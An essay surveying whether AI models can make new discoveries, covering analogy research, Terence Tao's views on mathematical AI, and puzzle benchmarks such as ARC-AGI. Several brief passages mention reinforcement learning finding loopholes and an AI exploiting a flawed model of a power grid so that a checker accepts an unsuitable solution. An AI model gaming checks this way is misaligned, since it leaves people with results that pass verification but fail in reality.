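The regress therefore doesn't show that modern discoveries need parts from nowhere. It does point to a difference between people and models, because people keep collecting new parts from the world. Galileo couldn't have learned that Jupiter has moons by combining older astronomical texts. A model that works only from text gets such facts after someone has written them down, unless it can run its own experiments or calculations. This limit matters a great deal in biology and much less in pure mathematics.

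### Dropping an assumption

A second objection is that some discoveries involve dropping an existing idea. Followers of Aristotle believed that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, and most astronomers believed that the Earth stands still. These beliefs supported each other. People argued that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land well to the west of it. Someone who only combined ideas that assumed both beliefs would seem unable to discover that either was wrong.

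But "the Earth moves" only denies an existing idea, and Aristarchus of Samos had proposed it in the third century BC. Reconciling the rest of physics with a moving Earth was much harder, and for this Galileo relied on familiar materials. A stone dropped from the mast of a smoothly moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, because the stone shares the ship's motion. If the Earth is like the ship and the tower is like the mast, a stone dropped from the tower should land at its foot too. Galileo also noted that a ball speeds up when it rolls down a slope and slows down when it rolls up one. Together, these two ordinary observations suggest that a ball on a level surface should do neither and, without friction, would keep going, which contradicts the assumption that motion needs a mover.

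Hofstadter and Sander give a later example. In 1905 Albert Einstein compared light with a gas. When a gas of *N* particles expands from volume *V*₀ to *V*, its entropy (roughly, its disorder) increases by

*kN* ln(*V*/*V*₀),

where *k* is a constant. For dilute light of frequency *ν* and total energy *E*, the increase is, in modern notation,

*k*(*E*/*hν*) ln(*V*/*V*₀),

where *h* is another constant. The two formulas are the same if *N* = *E*/*hν*, which means that the light behaves like a collection of separate packets with energy *hν* each. Physicists at the time were confident that light was a continuous wave. An analogy between two known formulas led Einstein to question that.

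These cases show that recombination can overturn an assumption, but not that doing so is easy. A theory with 20 assumptions has more than a million possible sets of assumptions to drop, and dropping the right set can make the theory's results worse at first. Copernicus's system was not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's when he published it, so a person or machine that keeps only immediate improvements would have rejected it. This is a serious problem for AI systems, since developers train them to produce results that a verifier can score at once.

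### Holyoak's doubts about machines

Holyoak, who has studied analogy for decades, accepts that it is basic to human creativity. Holyoak says AI has "clearly passed the bar" by the standard definition of creativity, but doubts that it is creative in the full sense because of how it meets that definition. Models don't choose their own problems, they learn by imitating human text and trying to satisfy users, and a person has to give them the analogy. According to Holyoak, as of February 2025 no AI had supplied the initial "analogical spark" of noticing unprompted that one thing might help explain another.

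The evidence in *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) is a comparison of two poems, one by Holyoak, who is also a poet, and one by GPT-5. Holyoak wrote the first over three and a half months. A line from a television drama prompted it, but it also drew on a recent fire that destroyed the family home, a patch of sea grass in Sweden and the birth of a son. GPT-5 wrote the second from the same prompt in a few seconds. Two expert poets, who didn't know which was which, found nuance in Holyoak's poem and bland platitudes in GPT-5's. This is a vivid account of how one person works, but one poem can't establish a general difference between human and AI creativity.

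The point about autonomy matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for whether a model can solve a given problem, since people also work on problems that others set. Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 300 years after Fermat stated it. The point about imitation applies to pretraining but not to reinforcement learning.

The missing spark is a better objection, because Gick and Holyoak's participants also found it hard to find the source. It can also be tested against evidence. In many of the Erdős solutions that Tao described, a person or an AI system had to notice that an obscure technique applied. When an AI system did this without a hint, it found the connection itself. However, the problem and the technique both came from mathematics, so they were more closely related than ponds and sound.

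### The dispute over letter strings

Psychologists have also tested people and models on the same analogies. The longest dispute concerns puzzles that Hofstadter devised. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, so in principle they isolate the ability to apply a relation from one case to another.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy tasks they tried, including letter-string problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that a general ability should not depend on the usual alphabet. They shuffled the letters, gave GPT-3 the new order and found that its performance fell. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large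 Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-4, using alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place and alphabets made of symbols. They found that unfamiliar variants hurt the models much more than people, but mainly on simple problems. On complicated ones, both did badly even with the normal alphabet.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues also tested children aged seven to nine in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). They gave everyone the same five kinds of puzzle in three alphabets. The percentages of correct answers are below.

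| | Latin | Greek | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did as well with strange symbols as with letters, while every model did worse with the symbols. But Stevenson and colleagues limited the models to ten tokens per answer, too few to reason in writing, so the table shows how the models performed without written reasoning.

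*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) proposes a different explanation for such failures. Finding the letter two places after *q* in a shuffled alphabet requires counting along a list, and GPT-4 was poor at counting. By itself, it solved 21.7 percent of the shuffled problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to turn letters into positions. When the experimenters told this version not to run code, it solved 22.5 percent.

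Stevenson and colleagues reply that children don't need a computer program to cope with a new alphabet. That is true, but coping with a new alphabet is a different ability from grasping the relation. GPT-4 had evidently grasped the relation, since it could apply it as soon as it had the letters' positions. It lacked a reliable way to represent an unfamiliar list. Newer models routinely reason in writing and use code, which removes much of this weakness. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, with the ordinary alphabet, even two small open models largely solved the "next letter" rule after two worked examples, though they did worse on the "previous letter" rule, as the children had.

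People are not always robust either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect. People answered 71 percent correctly on average, and small changes in wording caused similar errors in both groups. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated five of six models' answers to word analogies slightly higher than human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models did better because people gave many poor answers that the models avoided. This advantage disappeared when the comparison included only each group's most common answer.

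Analogies between distant domains are harder. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 puzzles in which a change in a grid of coloured squares stands for something in the world, such as ice melting in hot water or rings dropping onto a column. Students solved 58 percent on their first attempt. The best of the four models tested, GPT-5.2, solved 48 percent when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 12 attempts was correct. Newer models have since replaced all four. Recognising the analogy seemed to matter. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always identified the pulley and solved 67 percent, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none.

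### Borrowing from a distant domain

All these tests have a right answer. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026, first titled *Serendipity by Design*), Liu, Dubova and colleagues instead asked 140 people and seven models to invent new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. Half the time, participants had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, an octopus or a symphony orchestra, and the other half they started from something users needed. A model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style, and about a thousand other people rated them from 1 to 5.

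Borrowing raised the average originality of human ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, and people benefited from almost any source. The models scored higher than people under both instructions but gained nothing from borrowing on average. For the two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, borrowing helped more when the source was further from the product. It added a negligible 0.02 points over all pairings, 0.12 over the more distant half and 0.24 over the most distant tenth.

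Liu, Dubova and colleagues suggest that models already draw on a wide range of ideas without help, so only a very remote source leads them to new ones. They estimate that three of the models had trained on as much language as a person would encounter in 6,600 to 7,900 lifetimes. But breadth can't be the full explanation. If it were, the models with the widest knowledge should have gained the least from a distant source, but the two best models gained the most. Those two models may be better at using a source.

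People and models also borrowed different things. When asked to base a car on a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, whereas a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Among the ideas people produced by borrowing, the most original tenth, which included a desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, were as original as the models' best but 0.81 points less useful. In Gentner's terms, the models more often carried over relations and the people more often carried over attributes, although a single researcher classified all the ideas by hand.

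If models could only copy surface patterns, one would expect the opposite result. But the experimenters chose the sources, so the results don't test Holyoak's spark. Also, members of the public rated product ideas that were only a sentence or two long, and none of the products had to be built.

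## The case that models are broad and human experts are deep

Terence Tao compares models with people on two scales, breadth and depth, while both sides of the argument about recombination use a single scale, from copying to creating. In March 2026, Tao told Patel that models "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth", then limited the claim about depth to human experts. He called these strengths complementary and wanted to reorganise science to use both.

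*AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) recounts that in September 2024 Tao compared using an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026, he thought models were ready for serious use in both fields.

Some of the evidence was Tao's own experience, which is a single account, though a very well-informed one. Tao's papers now contained more code, more plots and deeper literature searches, and would have taken about five times as long to write without AI. But a paper like the ones Tao wrote in 2020 would take nearly as long as it did then, because Tao still solved the hardest part with pen and paper. When the standard methods left a gap in an argument, models could suggest ways to fill it, but testing the suggestions often wasted more time than it saved.

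Tao also said that the division is not strictly between people and machines. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin divided thinkers into foxes, who know a little about everything, and hedgehogs, who know one thing very well. Tao is a fox who often works with hedgehogs.

### Jumping without a ledge

Tao illustrates the difference with a mountain range in the dark, with walls of every height from three feet to a mile. Mathematicians explore it slowly, lighting candles, drawing maps and looking for ledges partway up. AI models are like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash, but when people set them loose in the range, they soon reached the tops of the lowest walls.

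Three such jumps would clear a fifteen-foot wall only if the machine could hold on between them, and Tao said that models couldn't. He said they either solved a problem outright or failed, and were very bad at making partial progress or finding intermediate goals.

In mathematics, a ledge is a partial result that someone can later start from. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are the curves of certain cubic equations. Andrew Wiles then knew what to work on to prove the theorem.

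Models also had no memory between sessions. A mathematician who spends a year failing to solve a problem usually gets better at related problems, but Tao pointed out that a model starts its next session with no new skills, although its work may become a tiny part of the training data for a later model.

This limit came partly from how people ran the models. Software can save notes or proved lemmas (intermediate results) for a model to read in a later session. The proof-writing system built by Hubert and colleagues went further by training on variants of a hard problem before answering it. But notes preserve results better than skill. Tao used to learn a clever argument and six months later remember only that he had once understood it, which was one reason he started a blog.

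Tao has distinguished artificial cleverness from artificial intelligence. When Patel asked for an example of the difference, Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One suggests a strategy, they test it, it fails and they modify it. Eventually they know what works and what doesn't, and can see a way forward. Tao said that models could imitate this a little but mostly relied on trial and error.

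### The Copernican view

Tao told Patel that people are going through "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution". They now have to stop placing human intelligence at the centre of the universe, as astronomers once had to stop placing the Earth there. Other kinds of intelligence have different strengths and weaknesses, so a task that is hard for people may be easy for a machine, and vice versa.

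Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that people have to reconsider what intelligence and creativity are, and how to measure them. Until recently, a good proof or painting was evidence of the thinking that usually produces one, but AI systems can now produce the work without that thinking. The same model may assert that all odd numbers are prime and then answer a difficult question more accurately than experts do. People once took chess as a test of intelligence, but largely abandoned it when programs began to win by searching through moves.

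The Copernican view is in some tension with Tao's distinction between cleverness and intelligence, because Tao's example of intelligence is a conversation between two people. The Copernican view gives no reason to think less of a machine that reached the same theorem through a million separate attempts. Building on partial progress matters because some problems may be out of reach without it, not because people work that way.

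How a solver works affects what readers learn. Klowden and Tao write that mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", which includes a sense of which steps were crucial and which were routine. They worry that a model trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which would pass every check but give little insight into why the theorem is true.

### Finding a rule and explaining it

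The history of astronomy shows why explanations matter. In the 1590s Johannes Kepler believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets. Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times as precise as any earlier ones, showed that this was wrong by about 10 percent. Kepler tried other ideas for about twenty years and found three laws that did fit, the third of which he published as an aside in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets.

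Patel compared Kepler to a language model at high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Kepler could try strange ideas because he could use Brahe's data to rule out the bad ones. Tao agreed that the data mattered as much as the ideas.

Kepler's third law says that

*T*² = *a*³,

where *a* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *T* is the time it takes to complete an orbit, in years. In 1772 Johann Bode popularised another rule, which concerned only the distances. Take the numbers 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, doubling each time after the first step, and add 0.4 to each. The table compares both rules with modern measurements.

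| | Distance | Distance by Bode's rule | Years per orbit | Years by Kepler's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.4 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.7 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Ceres | 2.77 | 2.8 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 10.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 19.6 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
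| Neptune | 30.1 | 38.8 | 165 | 165 |

In 1772 astronomers knew of no planet beyond Saturn and none at 2.8 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, where Bode's rule predicted one. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, close to the rule's next distance after Saturn, and Giuseppe Piazzi found the asteroid Ceres near 2.8 AU in 1801. These discoveries made the rule look like a law of nature, but it puts Neptune, discovered in 1846 at 30.1 AU, 29 percent too far out.

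Tao said that Kepler was "quite lucky" that a curve through six points turned out to be right. The table suggests luck played a smaller part. Kepler's law has one number to adjust, the power of *a*, and fits every planet almost exactly. Bode's rule has more numbers to adjust and an exception for Mercury, yet it misses Mars and Saturn by about 5 percent. A careful statistician could have trusted Kepler's law more than Bode's rule before anyone had seen Neptune.

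Neither rule explained anything, however. Isaac Newton explained Kepler's law in 1687. A planet moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². If *T*² = *kr*³, with the same constant *k* for every planet, this acceleration equals 4π²/(*kr*²), so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. Newton could test whether the Earth's pull weakens in the same way by using the Moon. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate 1/3,600 as much, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and period give the same figure.

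Newton's theory also explains why Kepler's law lasted and Bode's rule didn't. Any planet held by the Sun's gravity must follow Kepler's law, but gravity allows orbits at almost any distance, so there was no reason for Bode's rule to hold. Urbain Le Verrier later used the theory to predict Neptune's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

A model that could score formulas against a table of data might well find both Kepler's law and Bode's rule. Training a model to find explanations like Newton's would be harder, because nobody can immediately score their importance. Patel asked how anyone would spot a new idea as useful as the bit, the unit of information, among millions of machine-written papers. Tao answered that people would mostly have to rely on the test of time. Whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what people later do with it, so he doubted that developers could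 ever use reinforcement learning to find such explanations the way they use it for narrower problems.

### Reaching a level on every problem

Patel offered a more optimistic reading of Tao's mountain range. Patel argued that once models can solve some problems of a certain difficulty, they can solve all the problems at that level. Developers can copy a model, whereas nobody can make a million copies of Tao and give each one a century to work on a different problem. An AI system that was only as good as a human expert at each problem would therefore still achieve far more than the expert. Patel concluded that people should be especially optimistic about what human-level AI could do.

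Tao agreed, and proposed choosing problems differently to take advantage of models' breadth. Moderately competent models could survey a whole new field, make the easy observations and identify the "islands of difficulty" for experts to work on. Mathematicians could also run experiments. In November, FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reported that Tao compared this with medicine, where doctors once had only case studies and can now test a drug on a thousand people. Mathematicians have never tried one method on a thousand problems to see how often it works because, Tao joked, that would take a thousand graduate students.

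But Patel's argument works only if a model that can solve one problem can generally also solve those that experts find easier. If it can't, copying the model helps only with the problems that happen to suit it.

### When breadth can buy depth

Many shallow attempts can sometimes replace one deep attempt, depending mostly on what the solver can check along the way. Suppose a solution needs six insights, and a model has a one in ten chance of finding each insight on a given try, independently of the others. If it can check only the finished solution, it has to get all six right in the same attempt, which takes about a million attempts. If it can check each insight separately and keep the right ones, it needs about ten tries for each, or about 60 in total.

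Even a few checks make a large difference.

| What the solver can check | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Only the finished solution | 1,000,000 |
| The first three insights, then the last three | 2,000 |
| Two insights at a time | 300 |
| Each insight alone | 60 |

If a solution needs *n* insights and the solver has probability *p* of finding each one on a given try, it needs about 1/*p*^*n* tries without intermediate checks and *n*/*p* with a check on every insight. Breadth can therefore make up for a lack of depth in relatively few tries when the solver can recognise partial progress. Otherwise the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of insights.

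Tao's missing ledges are intermediate checks of this kind. Lean supplies some of them, since it can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that the lemma will help. Mathematicians often judge that less formally. For example, they expect prime numbers to behave in many ways like randomly chosen numbers, so they distrust a strategy that needs the primes to follow an unexpected pattern. Tao told Patel that a semi-formal language for strategies might let AI systems use such judgements, but called this "more of a wish than a plan". The language would have to resist cheating, because reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao's related rule of thumb that the amount of automation people can use before it becomes "slop" is roughly proportional to how stringent their verification is.

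By the same arithmetic, a moderately better model could suddenly solve many more problems. If its chance of finding each insight doubles to one in five, the number of tries needed without intermediate checks drops from 1,000,000 to 15,625, a factor of 64. With a check on every insight, the number drops only from 60 to 30.

All of this assumes that the model has some chance of finding each insight. If it has no chance of finding one of them, no number of tries will be enough. Those who think models can't invent techniques believe that some problems require an insight of this kind.

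### What a 2 percent success rate means

Tao warned Patel against judging models by the successes that people announce. In systematic studies, Tao said, an AI tool had a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 percent on any given problem. A 2 percent rate could mean that the model always solves the same 2 percent of problems and never solves the rest, or that it has a 2 percent chance on every problem. A single attempt at each problem can't distinguish these cases. After 100 attempts at each, the model will still have solved 2 percent of the problems in the first case, but about 87 percent in the second, since 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

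Real results can fall in between. In Brown and colleagues' test, 15.9 percent of software faults were repaired with one attempt each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts. If every fault had had the same 15.9 percent chance of repair per attempt, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them.

Other remarks by Tao suggest that the models of early 2026 were closer to having a fixed set of Erdős problems they could solve. About 600 problems were still open, and Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on all of them. If the models had even a 1 percent chance of solving each problem, a single sweep should have solved about six. But the sweeps produced only minor observations and some solutions already in the literature. The models had already solved the easiest problems, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

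Better models therefore helped much more than repeating the sweep did. Tao had expected the next big advance to add "a few more" solutions. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* reports that in the autumn OpenAI solved about 9 percent of roughly 4,000 difficult problems. This took an average of three hours of computing per question, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. These were different problems, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Tao's 1 or 2 percent, but it is hard to reconcile with the plateau he described in March.

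### How Tao's position changed

By August Tao had turned from what models could do to what mathematicians would want if models could soon handle a reasonable share of research-level tasks. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes five stages of mathematical work, of which solving a problem is only the first. Someone must also check the proof, explain it, get other mathematicians to absorb it and finally work it into the standard theory of the field. Tao expected AI systems to produce proofs faster than people could complete the later stages, and called the result "proof indigestion".

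Tao (2026) goes further in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He writes that people with enough computing and a leading model can now solve many open problems that experts had thought difficult, often without any special expertise. In March, Klowden and Tao had written that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. Tao had planned the Caltech talk more than a year ahead as "Machine Assisted Proof", but said when he posted the slides that recent events had changed it significantly. In October he also told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, that he was on a war footing and doing very little mathematics.

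The slides also change Tao's account of where AI does well. In March Tao had mainly contrasted neglected problems, which models could solve in one step, with deep ones that needed an expert. In October Tao contrasted mathematical problem-solving with tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Proofs are easy to verify and digitize, and models can learn from a large, high-quality literature. Tao called AI performance "extremely jagged", even within mathematics. The October contrast fits the autumn's evidence better and explains why mathematics, which people find so hard, should be among the first fields where AI succeeds.

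Later events have most weakened the claim that models can't keep partial progress and build on it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, according to CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. If each page were a single step and only one step in 100,000 went wrong, an argument of that length would be free of errors only about 8 percent of the time. A correct proof on this scale therefore almost certainly requires a way to save intermediate results and correct mistakes. But a long proof isn't necessarily deep, since it may be long because it splits a problem into many routine cases, as computer proofs of the four-colour theorem do.

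Tao still sees limits, noting in the slides that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even after enormous spending on computing. That is true, but it is weak evidence of a limit on models, because the frontier always consists of unsolved problems, no matter who or what solved the earlier ones.

The gap between finding an answer and understanding it is a more serious limit. Prospect's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’* quotes Tao's worry that AI can answer questions "without any understanding of where the answers come from". At Harvard in November, according to FAS Current, Tao said that AI still couldn't write a good textbook. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that in the Caltech lecture, Tao called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. In October,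 Tao was therefore concerned less with which problems models can solve than with what people gain from the solutions.

### Where the three views disagree

The predictions of the three views differ on three questions. For the view that models are broad and experts are deep, the table uses Tao's March version for the first two questions and the October version for the third.

| | Models only recombine | People recombine too | Models are broad, experts deep |
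|---|---|---|---|
| Do models fail on problems without a write-up? | Always, or whenever known methods aren't enough | No more than people do on equally hard problems | Mainly when the solution needs many dependent steps |
| Do models produce new techniques or concepts? | Neither, or no new concepts | Yes, if they can pick out the valuable combinations | Rarely, so experts have to supply them |
| Does success carry over to fields without a verifier? | Only where known methods are enough | Yes for proposing ideas, less so for choosing among them | Much less than in mathematics |

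Tao's March view and the sceptical view differ on why models fail at problems that have no written solution. On Tao's view, models should do well on a problem that experts have neglected, because it may have a short solution that nobody has published. They should do badly on a problem that experts have studied for decades, even if much of the necessary material is in print.

The question about techniques and concepts became easier to investigate in November. In March, Tao had told Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Mathematicians can now search the 250,000 pages from November for either one.

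The lack of a verifier matters most outside mathematics. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that Tao gave power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design as examples in a version of the talk at UCLA on 16 October. An AI system may find a solution that is correct for the mathematical model of a power grid but unsuitable for the grid itself, or one that exploits a loophole in the model. A proof checker would accept the calculation in both cases.

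## Whether models solve puzzles they cannot have memorised

The three views imply different results on problems that nobody has written up, and puzzles are an easy way to test the views. Anyone can invent a new puzzle and keep it off the internet, and untrained people can attempt it to provide a human score for comparison.

### Familiar problems with a change

Early tests used altered versions of problems that models already solved well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one assumption in each of eleven tasks. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 = 89, but in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the other models could do the changed tasks to some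 extent, but did much worse than on the originals, so their methods apparently depended in part on the usual conditions. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, though, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a solver has only memorised answers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models' average scores fell, but GPT-4o's hardly changed. Scores also varied from one version of the test to the next, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Some of that variation is due to chance, since a solver that gets each question right 90 percent of the time will typically score between 84 and 96 on a set of 100.

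Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores more, by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and about 65 for the weakest model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Numbers in school exercises are usually there for a reason, so the models may have misinterpreted the question, though a careful reader would still have counted the small kiwis.

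Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), caused a bigger dispute. Shojaee and colleagues lengthened four puzzles without changing their rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Models that reason in writing solved the small versions, but by about ten disks they almost never succeeded, even when the prompt included the method. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got longer.

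Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test partly measured how much text a model can output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, models could handle 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. These criticisms were fair, but they don't explain all the failures. Models failed the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, even though the list of 1,023 moves fits within the output limit, and they failed solvable river crossings that need only 11 moves.

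Compounding errors explain more of the failures on long puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 1,023 moves without a mistake in only 36 percent of attempts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues put the method in the prompt, had a small model choose one move at a time, and took a vote among repeated answers. Their system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was therefore a real weakness in depth, but better checking could remove it.

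All the models that failed these tests are now old, and a model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi or do sums in base nine with a few lines. The tests are also less useful now because anyone training a newer model could include the published problems in its data.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet had a more general reason to distrust high scores on familiar tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having almost no ability to generalise. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form,

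intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new board game, one after 100 practice games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition.

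*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a system that is more intelligent under this definition is also more general, because it can learn a wider range of skills. But the definition puts breadth of knowledge in the denominator, so a model that has read more gets less credit for the same solution. This is reasonable for measuring intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the solution is new. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

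Nobody can measure everything a language model knew before a test. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem by requiring only what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly everyone has. It includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that some things move with a purpose. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols.

### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unknown rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a pair from one of the original puzzles, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black.

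```
Input           Output
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

The rule that fits every pair is that black areas turn yellow when green encloses them, even if the green cells touch only at their corners. This pair would also fit a rule that a black cell turns yellow if it has green on its left and right, but in another pair such a cell stays black. After finding the rule, the solver has to get every cell of a larger grid right.

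The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and gives their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text hardly helped, and models that answer without written reasoning still did badly in March 2026. Scores rose when models began to reason before answering. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only retrieve text from their training data, since reasoning for longer adds nothing to that data.

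Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the cost of a leading score on ARC-AGI-1 also fell, from about $4,500 per puzzle to $12 in a year. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a much cheaper program, with no neural network, that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

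### Practising on similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of grid puzzles, then train it on the ones it solves correctly. A private puzzle may then be new only in its details. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both grid tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

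This contamination differs from having the answers. It shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but not how much that helped. Small specialised systems give some idea of how much practice alone can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. A model can therefore score well on the older test without broad knowledge, but the skill carries over only partly to harder puzzles of the same kind.

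Specialised systems have since improved on the harder test too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's competition with a system that can run offline and scored 91.25 percent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03 percent.

Chollet's measure of intelligence has experience in the denominator, so the same score counts for less when the solver has practised more. The solver still isn't recalling answers, because it has to find a rule it hasn't been given. But after practice, the puzzle is more like a new exercise in a familiar subject than a new subject.

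### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. Only 25 are public, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal.

In the game ls20, for example, pressing a key moves a small block and shortens a bar. Moving the block over certain places changes a symbol elsewhere on the screen. From this, a player can work out that the bar is a supply of energy and that the symbol works like a key. The player has to match the target's colour, shape and rotation and then reach it before the energy runs out (jyesawtellrickson, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). Pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player learned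 in earlier ones.

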